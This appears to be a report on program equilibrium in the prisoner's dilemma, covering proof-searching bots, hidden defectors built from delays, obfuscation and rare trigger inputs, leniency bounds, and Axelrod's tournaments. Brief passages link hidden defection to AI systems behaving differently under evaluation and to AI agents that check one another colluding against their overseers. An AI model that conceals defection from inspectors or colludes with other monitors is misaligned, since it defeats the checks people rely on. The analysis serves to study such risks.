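The author also has to avoid shortcuts that exist but are hard to find. Suppose the defector squares a number t times, each time keeping the remainder after division by N, where N is the product of two large secret primes. The only known method without the primes is to do all t squarings, but someone who has them can get the answer with a few thousand multiplications for an N of the size cryptographers commonly use, even if t is a trillion. A proof can state the two primes and verify them by multiplying. An exhaustive search with a large enough budget would therefore catch this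 defector, because it would try the right primes, but a heuristic search would miss it unless it could factor N.

All of these defectors are slow, but an inspector that can run the opponent for long enough does not need a proof. Running the hashing program for a few minutes would show that it defects.

### Slow code and opaque code

Code can also be hard to read without being slow. A programmer might give every variable a meaningless name, scatter a simple decision over thousands of lines and bury it in irrelevant arithmetic. None of this hides a defection in a one-shot game if the program runs quickly. The opponent's input will be the inspector's own code, so the inspector can run the opponent on that code and check what it does. A proof search with a large enough budget reaches the same answer as writing out the run step by step. The exception is an opponent that simulates the inspector,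 where the difficulty comes from the regress of each program simulating the other, not from unreadable code.

Opaque code helps a defector when the inspector cannot run it on the actual input. The opponent's action might depend on a random number drawn after the inspection, or on a message that arrives later. Duclaux and colleagues mention a related case in which a player can test the opponent's program only on a set of chosen inputs. The program can then defect undetected on any other input, which they compare to AI systems that can tell an evaluation from real use.

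Cryptographers call the practice of making code hard to understand program obfuscation. The strongest form of obfuscator would turn any program into one that does the same thing but whose code reveals nothing beyond what a person could learn by running it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method achieves this for every program. Their counterexample is a program that outputs a secret when its input is a program that behaves the same way. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can get the secret by running the program on its own code, while someone who can only submit inputs has no such program to submit.

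Later work achieved a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that two programs of the same size that compute the same function be impossible to tell apart in practice once obfuscated. Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013, and Jain, Lin and Sahai based a construction on well-studied assumptions in 2021. A programmer could use such a method to hide a trigger, a rare input on which an otherwise cooperative program defects. If the trigger is hard enough to find, no inspector with realistic computing time could distinguish this program from one that always cooperates. An inspector that tried every possible input would still reach the trigger, and a short run on it would prove the defection.

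Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. So no inspector can correctly sort all programs into those that cooperate with every cooperator and those that do not. This remains impossible even if every program is sure to halt, because a program could be written to defect only if some unrelated computation finishes within as many steps as the program's input has characters. But the theorem doesn't imply that any particular program is hard to analyze. An inspector can still predict a single match against a program that halts by running it on that match's input. The theorem also allows the inspector unlimited time, so it doesn't show how long a proof or a simulation has to be.

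## Can a lenient program be exploited by code that hides nothing?

Unlike the hidden defectors described so far, DUPOC(k) was not written to make its defection hard to prove. Its code is as short as CUPOD(k)'s and does not mention CUPOD, and it cooperates with any opponent whose cooperation it can prove within its budget. Yet Duclaux and colleagues prove that when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k) in their proof system, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for every k. With the usual payoffs, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0.

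Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome for large k in 2022 and left it as an open problem. They saw a natural argument based on the symmetry between the two programs, but that symmetry is not exact. The argument is that symmetric programs should take opposite actions, and DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates because no opponent can exploit it. However, swapping C and D in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD's code, but the proof checker that both programs call doesn't change. The checker might accept a short proof about cooperation that has no equally short counterpart about defection.

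### Swapping the two actions

Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem with a proof system that treats the two actions alike. If cooperation were the number 0 and defection the number 1, a proof could use facts about 0 that are false of 1. Their system instead has a symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They include two versions of the axiom, with the symbols in opposite orders, so exchanging the symbols turns each version into the other.

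Suppose we exchange the two symbols throughout any proof in this system. The axioms of Peano arithmetic don't contain them, so they stay the same, and the axiom about actions becomes its other version. The rules of logic work the same way whichever symbol a line contains, so every step remains valid. The result is a proof of the original sentence's mirror image, with the same number of symbols. A sentence therefore has a proof of length k or less exactly when its mirror image does.

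A sentence about a program refers to it through a number that encodes it. Swapping the action symbols would not change that number, so a sentence about DUPOC would still be about DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression that computes its number from the two action symbols. Swapping the symbols then turns the expression for DUPOC into the expression for CUPOD.

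The outcome of the match then takes four steps:

1. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof of "CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)", and CUPOD(k) searches for a proof of "DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k)".
2. These two sentences are mirror images, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect. But DUPOC would have found a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and a sound system cannot prove a falsehood.
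4. So both searches fail and both programs take their defaults. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

No step depends on the size of k, so raising both budgets together doesn't help CUPOD. But the second step depends on the symmetry that Duclaux and colleagues built into their system. If a proof and its mirror image differed in length by even a few symbols, one search could succeed while the other ran out of budget. The conjecture is still open for systems without the symmetry.

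The result comes from a recent preprint, but Lean has checked the whole argument. Language-model agents wrote most of the Lean code, which doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid. A sceptical reader would need to examine the ten definitions the proofs depend on, such as the definition of proof length, because Lean cannot check that they describe the game the reader has in mind.

### Defection by default

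The swapping argument shows that CUPOD finds no proof that DUPOC defects, but not why such a proof is so long. DUPOC defects on CUPOD because its search failed, so a proof of the defection has to rule out every candidate that DUPOC tried. By contrast, when a program defects because its search succeeded, a proof only has to reproduce what the search found.

Such a proof would also establish Con(n) from the last section, with n close to k, because a contradiction of that length would have let DUPOC's search succeed. Whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols is still an open question, but the swapping argument determines the outcome of this match either way.

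Although CUPOD loses to a program whose author may never have heard of it, it does better against one designed to cheat it. CupodTrollBot, which Duclaux and colleagues also analyze, searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD(k). It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against CUPOD, the search succeeds and CupodTrollBot defects. CUPOD with a large budget can prove this, so it defects too.

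CUPOD's cooperation is also a default, so DUPOC finds no proof of it. If DUPOC had found one, it would have cooperated and both players would have received 3. DUPOC's author earns 5 because the search failed, and therefore has no incentive to improve it.

### Unequal budgets

The theorem covers only programs with the same budget. When one budget is vastly larger than the other, the outcome follows from the last section's results about proof length. Suppose CUPOD's budget K is large enough to write out DUPOC(k)'s entire search as a proof. That search covers about 100ᵏ strings, so K must be larger than that. To cooperate, DUPOC(k) would have to prove that CUPOD's search fails, and for large enough K every such proof is longer than k. DUPOC(k) therefore defects by default. CUPOD proves this defection by writing out the failed search, so it defects too.

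If DUPOC has the enormous budget instead, CUPOD cannot prove that DUPOC's search fails, so CUPOD cooperates. DUPOC can write out CUPOD's whole search, which proves that CUPOD cooperates, so DUPOC cooperates too.

| Budgets | DUPOC's payoff | CUPOD's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 0 |
| CUPOD's vastly larger | 1 | 1 |
| DUPOC's vastly larger | 3 | 3 |

An author who wants to exploit CUPOD with DUPOC should therefore match its budget and not greatly exceed it.

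### Two CUPODs

For large k, CUPOD(k) and a copy of itself both defect when they play each other. This is surprising because each copy defects only if it finds a proof that the other defects. Neither has an independent reason to defect, so one would expect both searches to fail and both copies to cooperate.

The same puzzle arises with two DUPOCs, where each seems to be waiting for the other to cooperate first. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to discuss this case in small groups for about five minutes. About 95% predicted that the searches would fail. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he and dozens of other mathematicians and computer scientists all gave the wrong answer at first.

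A proof about the first copy can show what a search would do without carrying it out, and it can refer to itself. It therefore doesn't have to describe the second copy proving something about the first, which is proving something about the second, and so on forever. People usually expect this regress, which would occur if the proof had to replay the searches.

The relevant result is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Let X be any sentence. If a proof system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", then it can prove X. Critch illustrates how strange this is with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. A sound system therefore cannot prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" when X is false, even though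 that sentence may seem obvious from outside the system.

For some sentences about programs, though, the system can easily prove that a short enough proof of the sentence would make it true. One such self-fulfilling sentence, X, is "CUPOD(k) defects against a copy of itself". If X has a proof of k characters or fewer, CUPOD finds it and defects, which makes X true. Anyone can establish this by reading the code, without knowing whether such a proof exists.

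Critch's bounded version of the theorem applies to proofs of limited length. If the system can prove, for all large k, that a proof of X within k characters would make X true, then X has a proof within k characters for every k above some threshold. Both copies of CUPOD find this proof and defect.

The proof of the theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Call it L, and let it state "if L has a short proof, then both programs defect". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. The argument, which Critch and colleagues give for two DUPOCs, runs like this for two CUPODs:

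1. Suppose L has a short proof. By checking that proof, the system can prove that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof that both programs defect.
2. Both searches find this proof, so both programs defect.
3. The first two steps show that if L has a short proof, then both programs defect. This is exactly what L states, so the steps amount to a proof of L.
4. That proof of L is itself short. By L, both programs defect.

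For large enough k, the proof fits within the budget of k. The number k appears in the proof, but the proof doesn't involve running a search up to k, so its length depends on the number of digits in k.

Nobody has computed how large k has to be. The degree-16 bound from the last section is enough for the theorem, but it allows for a very high threshold. Even for a proof of only log₂ k symbols, the bound on the budget needed to verify it stays above k until k passes about 10³². The budget actually needed could be much smaller. When the budget is too small to find any proof, two CUPODs cooperate by default and get 3 each. When both have a large enough budget, they get only 1 each.

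### Two DUPOCs

Exchanging C and D throughout the argument shows that two DUPOCs with large budgets cooperate. Here the self-fulfilling sentence is that DUPOC cooperates with its copy, and each program cooperates when it finds the proof. Together with the match between DUPOC and CUPOD, this gives the following payoffs at a large common budget, with the row player's first:

| | Other submits CUPOD | Other submits DUPOC |
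|---|---|---|
| **Submit CUPOD** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Submit DUPOC** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

A player choosing between these two programs does better with DUPOC, whatever the other player submits. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player has a dominant choice, but here both players get 3 by making it. Critch and colleagues note that many readers expect the reverse, because CUPOD never exploits anyone and so seems more cooperative.

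Two DUPOCs also form a program equilibrium when players can submit any program. DUPOC cooperates only with programs that cooperate, so no program earns more than 3 against it. If DUPOC(k) is available, CUPOD(k) cannot be part of an equilibrium in pure strategies, where each player submits one program. The best reply to CUPOD earns 5 and leaves CUPOD with 0, and the player who submitted CUPOD could get at least 1 by always defecting.

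Critch and colleagues suggest a human counterpart. Two institutions each have a policy of cooperating once they are sure the other will. They inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. The document is circular and includes no means of enforcement, but the inspection records show that each institution will act on a credible prediction. Each reads the document, expects cooperation and cooperates. A prediction of defection could likewise be self-fulfilling between two institutions that behave like CUPOD.

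### CUPOD among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues also worked out every match among eight programs with a large common budget. They use payoffs of 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. CUPOD and DUPOC score as follows:

| Opponent | How the opponent decides | CUPOD gets | DUPOC gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 2 | 2 |
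| DefectBot | Always defects | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | Copies what the other program does against CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other program does against DefectBot | 2 | 3* |
| OBot | Cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | Defects on programs that cooperate with DefectBot, then tests the rest for cooperation | 2 | 3* |
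| DUPOC | Defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation | −1 | 2 |
| CUPOD | Cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection | 0 | 3 |
| **Average** | | **7/8** | **15/8** |

DUPOC has the highest average of the eight. CUPOD's average is the same as CooperateBot's, so its proof searches bring no net gain on this measure. The searches protect it from DefectBot and lead DBot and EBot, which both exploit CooperateBot, to cooperate with it. But OBot and DUPOC cooperate with CooperateBot and defect on CUPOD, and CUPOD's own copy also defects on it.

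DUPOC is the only one of the eight programs that exploits CUPOD. The averages depend on which opponents are listed. Without DUPOC, for instance, CUPOD's average would rise to 8/7 and CooperateBot's would fall to 5/7.

For the starred entries, Duclaux and colleagues assume by convention that DUPOC can't prove within its budget that DBot or EBot will cooperate, so it defects by default and exploits both. DBot cooperates with DUPOC because DUPOC defects against DefectBot, which it does because its search fails. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DUPOC has to prove that its search against DefectBot fails, and nobody knows whether it can do that within its budget. The same problem arises with EBot. If the proofs do fit, DUPOC cooperates with both programs and its average falls to 13/8, the same as TitForTatBot's.

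### Equilibria and populations

A player could also choose a program at random, with fixed probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues computed every equilibrium of this kind among the eight programs and found three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate. The second is a single equilibrium that mixes CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, with mutual cooperation in 11 of 18 matches. In the third, both players always defect. None of these equilibria includes CUPOD.

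In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. They may submit CooperateBot and TitForTatBot the rest of the time, since all three programs cooperate with one another and earn 2 per match. DUPOC is necessary because the other two are exploitable. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and nothing against the others, so it would average more than 2 if CooperateBot's probability were above 2/3. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot and 3 against TitForTatBot. With CooperateBot at 2/3, TitForTatBot can have at most 2/9 before OBot becomes the better choice, so DUPOC must have the remaining 1/9. CUPOD earns −1 against DUPOC, so in these equilibria it averages at most 5/3, less than the 2 earned by the programs already in use.

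To see which equilibrium a population might reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures of the eight programs. A program's share grew when its average payoff exceeded the population's average and shrank when it fell below. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation:

| Surviving programs | Populations |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DUPOC, TitForTatBot | 955 |
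| DUPOC, TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DUPOC | 8 |
| CooperateBot, DUPOC | 7 |

Every time, DUPOC survived with a final share of at least 15% and CUPOD died out. Under the opposite convention for the two starred matches, 959 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped.

Eight programs are a small sample, so Duclaux and colleagues repeated the exercise with other lists. Removing CUPOD left the equilibrium groups unchanged. Adding CupodTrollBot and a counterpart that defects only on DUPOC reduced the share of populations reaching full cooperation to 97.5%. The share returned to 100% when they also added two programs that search for proofs of conditional statements. One, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. CIMCIC survived alongside DUPOC in every population, so DUPOC is not the only strict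 program that can sustain cooperation.

CIMCIC may also exploit CUPOD. If neither program finds the proof it needs within its budget, CIMCIC defects by default and CUPOD cooperates by default, as in the match with DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues could not rule out mutual cooperation or mutual defection, because the outcome again depends on how long it takes to prove that a search fails.

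## How much does a hidden defector gain, and how lenient can a program afford to be?

A hidden defector earns 5 against CUPOD(k), while open cooperation would have earned it 3, so its author gains T − R = 2 by hiding the defection. CUPOD's author gets 0 instead of 3. A strict program would still have received only 1 against the same defector, so the lenient default accounts for just one point of that three-point loss. More seriously, the default gives the opponent a reason to defect.

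A program could also be partly lenient, cooperating after only some inconclusive inspections. It would do so often enough to help honest complex programs but too rarely to make hiding worthwhile. The four payoffs determine which rates achieve both. The derivation below is new to this report, although a published condition on the ε-grounded fair bot is a special case of it.

### The bound on leniency

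An inspector with leniency rate g makes the same move as its opponent if it determines what that move is. Otherwise, it cooperates with probability g. SIM(s), the simulator that DELAY(s) outlasted, has g = 1, and a strict simulator has g = 0.

The opponent's author can submit a legible cooperator, which earns R, or a hidden defector, which earns T with probability g and P otherwise. Hiding does not pay if

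gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, or equivalently g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the hidden defector averages 1 + 4g, so the largest safe leniency rate is 1/2.

| Leniency rate g | Hidden defector's average payoff | Inspector's average payoff against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |

The inspector's payoff drops abruptly at the bound. If the rate is below 1/2, an opposing author who wants the highest payoff submits a legible cooperator, and the inspector gets 3. If the rate is just above 1/2, that author submits a hidden defector instead, and the inspector gets slightly less than 0.5. An inspector's author who is unsure of the opponent's payoffs should therefore choose a rate well below the bound.

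The bound falls as the temptation T rises. With the other payoffs unchanged, it is 2/3 at T = 4, 1/4 at T = 9 and 1/10 at T = 21. A lower P raises the bound, because the hidden defector then does worse whenever the inspector defects. S has no effect, because the inspector receives it, not the defector. The same ratio also helps determine how often generous tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games, can forgive a defection.

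In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oesterheld (2022) states that, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two ε-grounded fair bots form a cooperative equilibrium if neither ε exceeds 2/3 and at least one is positive. For those payoffs, the limit on g, (R − P)/(T − P), is also 2/3. The limits match because the bot cooperates with probability ε whatever its opponent does, so a defector benefits from ε in the same way that a hidden defector benefits from g. However, a tiny ε is enough to stop the chain of simulations, while g must be substantial to help honest complex programs much.

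Leniency can also lead a potential partner to defect. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to exploit unconditional cooperators, cooperates only with programs that defect on an always-defector. In Oesterheld's version, it must prove that the program defects on an always-defector with probability at least θ. If θ is 0.9, PrudentBot defects on any ε-grounded bot with ε above 0.1, a threshold far below the limit of 2/3. An inspector that is lenient only after inconclusive inspections should do better on this test, because an always-defector is easy to analyze. But a version of PrudentBot that used a hidden defector for the test would detect the leniency.

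### The opponent must not be able to predict the draw

The bound applies only if the opponent cannot predict when the inspector will be lenient. Suppose half of all inspectors are strict and half are fully lenient, so an unreadable program meets cooperation half the time on average. Because programs can read each other's code, a defector can check which kind of inspector it faces, cooperate legibly with the strict ones, and use a hidden defection only against the lenient ones. It then averages gT + (1 − g)R, which is 4 when g is 1/2 and exceeds 3 for any g above zero.

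A single inspector must therefore draw a random number that its opponent cannot predict. If the inspector computed the number from a seed written in its code, the opponent could compute the same number and defect only when it would lead to leniency.

### The cost of hiding and the chance of detection

So far, hiding has been free and has always worked. Let c be the extra cost of writing and running a hidden defector instead of a legible cooperator, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Let d be the probability that the inspection detects the defection anyway, in which case both programs defect. The hidden defector's average payoff is then P + (1 − d)g(T − P) − c, and hiding does not pay if

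g ≤ (R − P + c)/((1 − d)(T − P)).

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, the program can be fully lenient. With the usual payoffs, the bound is (2 + c)/(4(1 − d)):

| Cost c | Chance of detection d | Largest safe leniency rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

A cost of 2 makes full leniency safe because it cancels the gain from exploiting a cooperator. With no cost, a detection probability of 1/2 is enough, because the defector gets 5 half the time and 1 otherwise, which averages to 3, the same as for cooperating. In general, full leniency is safe when d is at least (T − R − c)/(T − P), so an inspector doesn't have to catch every defector.

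Hiding takes almost no computing time for DELAY(s) and perhaps a few minutes for the defector that repeatedly applies a hash function, while ANTI(k) is too slow to run except at very small budgets.

A fixed computing cost protects the inspector less as the stakes rise. If hiding costs $2 and each payoff point is worth $1, full leniency is safe. The bound on leniency falls to 0.55 if each point is worth $10, and to 0.5005 at $1,000 a point. The cost of writing the code also matters less if its author can reuse it in many games.

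*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) studies a different kind of penalty, in which a player's payoff shrinks by a fixed proportion with each step of computation. In one example, the Largest Integer Game, the player who names the larger number wins. Without a penalty for computing time, a player can always beat the other's number by naming a larger one. The contest between a simulator and a delaying defector is similar, since the defector's author can always choose a delay longer than the simulator's budget. With discounting, the Largest Integer Game has approximate equilibria, in which neither player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

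Discounting limits delay in the same way. If each step reduces the payoff by one part in a billion, a defector that would earn 5 immediately has less than 3 left after about 511 million steps. A fully lenient simulator that can run for longer than that is safe from delay. Raising the stakes does not help the defector, because the discount is proportional. The simulator's own payoff also shrinks while it runs, but it runs that long only against slow opponents.

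The rules of the game can also raise c. In a tournament that Filan describes, the organizers disqualified programs that ran for too long and limited the length of the code. A program that delays too long therefore loses its entire payoff. The length limit rules out padding and thousands of lines of tangled code, but DELAY(s) and ANTI(k) are short enough to fit within a modest limit.

Raising d is harder, because the defector's author can test the code in advance. If the inspector is deterministic and its code is known, the author can run it on each draft of the defector and discard any that the inspector catches. The chance of detection is then either 0 or 1. It can lie in between only if the inspector randomizes or the author is unsure which inspector the program will face. For instance, an inspector could pick half its games at random and simulate the opponent in those for longer than the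 rules allow any opponent to run. This gives d = 1/2 against a deterministic defector that relies on delay, and takes about half the computation of simulating every opponent for that long.

### Authors who cannot write legible code

The bound also assumes that the opponent's author could have submitted a readable program that cooperates. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld questions how many real programs anyone could prove things about. If an author can only write unreadable programs, a low leniency rate gives that author no reason to cooperate.

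Such a program averages gR + (1 − g)S = 3g if it cooperates, and 1 + 4g if it defects and the inspector never detects it. At every leniency rate g, defecting earns 1 + g more. At g = 1/2, a complex program that cooperates averages only 1.5, half of what a legible cooperator gets.

Detection can make cooperation worthwhile again. Suppose the inspector detects an unreadable defector with probability d and never mistakes a cooperator for a defector. The defector then averages 1 + 4g(1 − d), and cooperation earns at least as much if g ≥ 1/(4d − 1). The leniency rate g must be at least 1/2 when d = 3/4, and leniency must be full (g = 1) when d = 1/2. If d is below 1/2, no leniency rate is enough.

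The inspector must therefore show these authors a minimum level of leniency, because their programs gain from cooperating only if the inspector cooperates often enough in return. If d is at least 1/2, the inspector can be fully lenient without giving either kind of author a reason to defect. Whether full leniency benefits the inspector also depends on the share of hidden defectors among the unreadable programs it meets.

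### When hiding is free and certain

At the other extreme, hiding carries no penalty and the inspector never detects it. Duclaux and colleagues analyze this case in a model of partial transparency, where a program receives a signal about its opponent instead of the full source code. The signal is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A fixed rule determines which signal each program produces, and programs that produce the same signal look identical to the opponent.

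A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent observes. More precisely, for any program the player might submit, any signal that program might receive and any action, some program produces the same signal for the opponent as the original and takes that action when it receives the given signal. In the prisoner's dilemma, every program that cooperates then has a counterpart that defects but looks the same to the opponent.

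Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, pure program equilibria yield exactly the outcomes of the ordinary game's pure Nash equilibria. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two programs form an equilibrium in which player 1 takes action a and player 2 takes action b.
2. If another action x would earn player 1 more against b, player 1 can submit a program that produces the same signal as before and takes action x.
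3. Player 2's program receives the same signal and still takes action b. Player 1 therefore gains by switching, so the original programs were not in equilibrium.
4. The same argument applies to player 2. So in any program equilibrium, each action is a best reply to the other, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.
5. Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, the players can submit programs that always take those actions. Switching programs cannot change the opponent's action, so neither player gains by it.

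Since the prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, cooperation disappears.

A game with just two programs shows how this happens. Program X cooperates if its opponent carries a green label and defects otherwise. Program Y always defects. X carries a green label, and the outcome depends on the colour of Y's label:

| Programs submitted | Payoffs if Y's label is green | Payoffs if Y's label is red |
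|---|---|---|
| X and X | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Y and X | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| X and Y | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Y and Y | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If both labels are green, X cannot distinguish Y from a copy of itself. Choosing between X and Y is then the same as choosing between cooperation and defection, and each player does better with Y. If Y's label is red, a player who switches from X to Y gets 1 instead of 3, so two copies of X form an equilibrium.

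Duclaux and colleagues compare the theorem to Bengt Holmström's 1979 principle about employment contracts. Tying pay to an additional signal can improve a contract only if the signal reveals something new about the worker's conduct. Similarly, a program can reward cooperation only if its information about the opponent depends on whether the opponent cooperates.

The theorem covers only equilibria in which each player submits a single program. If the opponent chooses among several programs at random, a player may receive several signals. A successful switch would then need one program that gives the best reply to all of them, and the definition does not guarantee that such a program exists.

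Losing cooperation would be welcome in the application that Duclaux and colleagues have in mind. Their players are AI agents assigned to evaluate or challenge one another, and if they cooperate, they are colluding against the people who rely on those checks. A designer could make that collusion harder to sustain by limiting what the agents can learn about each other.

### How close real inspection comes to this limit

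The theorem requires every signal to come from at least two programs, because a defecting double must produce the same signal as the program it replaces. Programs that read each other's full source code do not meet this condition. Each program then has its own signal, so even an exact-copy test can detect the switch.

However, a program with a limited budget may use much less information than it receives. For example, CUPOD(k) cooperates with the hidden defector ANTI(k) as it does with a program that always cooperates. The theorem's proof needs a defecting double only for the programs submitted in equilibrium, so the same argument applies here. Anyone who cooperates with CUPOD(k) could switch to ANTI(k) without changing CUPOD(k)'s action.

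Hiding doesn't work against DUPOC(k), which Critch and colleagues proved never cooperates with a defector. Free and undetectable hiding therefore destroys only the cooperation that depends on a lenient default, not on a proof. An inspector that also looks for proofs of cooperation can still be lenient up to the bound of (R − P)/(T − P), because a legible cooperator that switches to a hidden defector loses the inspector's certain cooperation and gets it only with probability g.

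Duclaux and colleagues also tested how much information cooperation requires, using the same eight programs as in their other experiments. Each signal gave most weight to programs that resembled the opponent, either in their actions or in the structure of their code. A program cooperated if its signal gave a total probability of at least α to opponents with which it would cooperate. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the signals had to remove before full cooperation became an equilibrium:

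| Required probability α | Signals based on actions | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling among four programs. One of these, CUPOD, had died out in every simulation with full source code. The thresholds assume that DUPOC cannot prove certain failed searches within its budget. If it can, cooperation also appears in separate ranges at lower levels of information.

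The results suggest that cooperation can survive considerable uncertainty if programs don't require certainty before cooperating. But the results probably understate the danger from hidden defectors, because the eight programs stayed the same throughout and nobody wrote a defector to resemble a cooperator as closely as possible. A signal can remove most of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity and still fail to distinguish a cooperator from a defector that closely resembles it.

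Outside these models, inspection often fails because nobody reveals the code. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of trading firms, which have good reason to keep their programs secret because the programs compete in a roughly zero-sum game. If an opponent sees nothing, any change in behaviour is undetectable, and the theorem applies even if the code is simple. Institutions reveal more. Oesterheld notes that one government can read another's laws and constitution, and could even study what its officials write on social media. To defect undetected, a government would have to leave all of this evidence unchanged.

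## How does this compare with exploiting forgiving strategies in repeated games?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play many rounds, and each sees the other's earlier moves. They cannot read each other's code, but they must still decide how lenient to be. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, calls a strategy forgiving if it tends to cooperate after the other player has defected. Forgiveness repairs cooperation after a mistake, but an exploiter can take advantage of it.

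The game needs two conditions beyond the usual order of the payoffs. Mutual cooperation must give each player a higher average payoff than taking turns exploiting each other, which it does here because 3 exceeds the average of 5 and 0. The players must also not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, since neither could be punished later. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

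### Tit for tat and accidental defections

The best-known strategy for this game, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit for tat players each get 3 in every round. A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every round after that.

Mistakes, however, can disrupt cooperation between two tit for tat players. Suppose one defects by accident in round 10. The other defects in response in round 11, the first retaliates in round 12, and they keep alternating, averaging 2.5 each per round. A second mistake may restore cooperation, but it may also leave both players defecting in every round. If mistakes keep occurring, however rarely, the four combinations of moves become equally common over a long enough match, and each player averages 2.25, the same as if both had tossed coins.

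Axelrod saw the same effect in a computer tournament, where the first defection was deliberate. An entry called JOSS played tit for tat but also defected 10% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. It made these extra defections against tit for tat in rounds 6 and 25, and both programs defected in every round after that. After 200 rounds, tit for tat had 236 points and JOSS had 241, while each would have had 600 if both had always cooperated.

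Tit for two tats is more forgiving than tit for tat. It defects only after two defections in a row, so an isolated mistake affects a single round. But an opponent who knows the rule can defect every second round and never trigger retaliation. The exploiter then alternates between 5 and 3 points, an average of 4, while tit for two tats alternates between 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. Against ordinary tit for tat, the same pattern alternates between 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, so the exploiter would do better to cooperate every round and get 3.

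### Tit for two tats in Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, reported the first tournament in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Most of the entrants were experts in game theory. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit for tat won with an average of 504 points per match. Axelrod calculated that tit for two tats would have won against the same field with an average of 532. He had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program, but none submitted it.

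*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes the second tournament, whose 62 entrants had all seen this analysis. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith submitted tit for two tats, which finished 24th. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod explains that some entrants had learned from the first tournament to be forgiving, while others had learned to expect forgiving opponents they could exploit.

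David Gladstein's entry, TESTER, defects in the first round to see how its opponent reacts. If the opponent ever defects, TESTER cooperates once as an apology and plays tit for tat for the rest of the match. Otherwise it cooperates in rounds two and three and then defects every other round. It never defects twice in a row, so tit for two tats never retaliates. Tit for tat retaliates immediately, and the two programs then cooperate until the end. Each loses one point because of the test, since it gets 5 points in one of the first two rounds and 0 in the other, instead of 3 in both.

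TESTER also exploited programs designed to calculate their best response. Three entries used versions of a method that estimated how the opponent reacted to cooperation and defection. TESTER cooperated slightly more than half the time after they cooperated, so they kept cooperating. Defecting immediately would have earned them more, since TESTER would have responded by cooperating.

Craig Feathers's TRANQUILIZER probes more cautiously. It usually cooperates for a dozen or two rounds before its first unprovoked defection, and defects more often if the opponent doesn't retaliate. As long as it averages at least 2.25 points a round, it never defects twice in a row or in more than a quarter of rounds. Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, part of an open-source library of strategies, includes a version based on the original program. After each unprovoked defection,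 this version records its payoff in that round and the next. If the opponent keeps cooperating, the chance of another such defection rises from about 5% towards 25%, but the program always cooperates in the round after one. Against tit for two tats, it would eventually defect in about a fifth of rounds, averaging 3.4 points a round to its opponent's 2.4.

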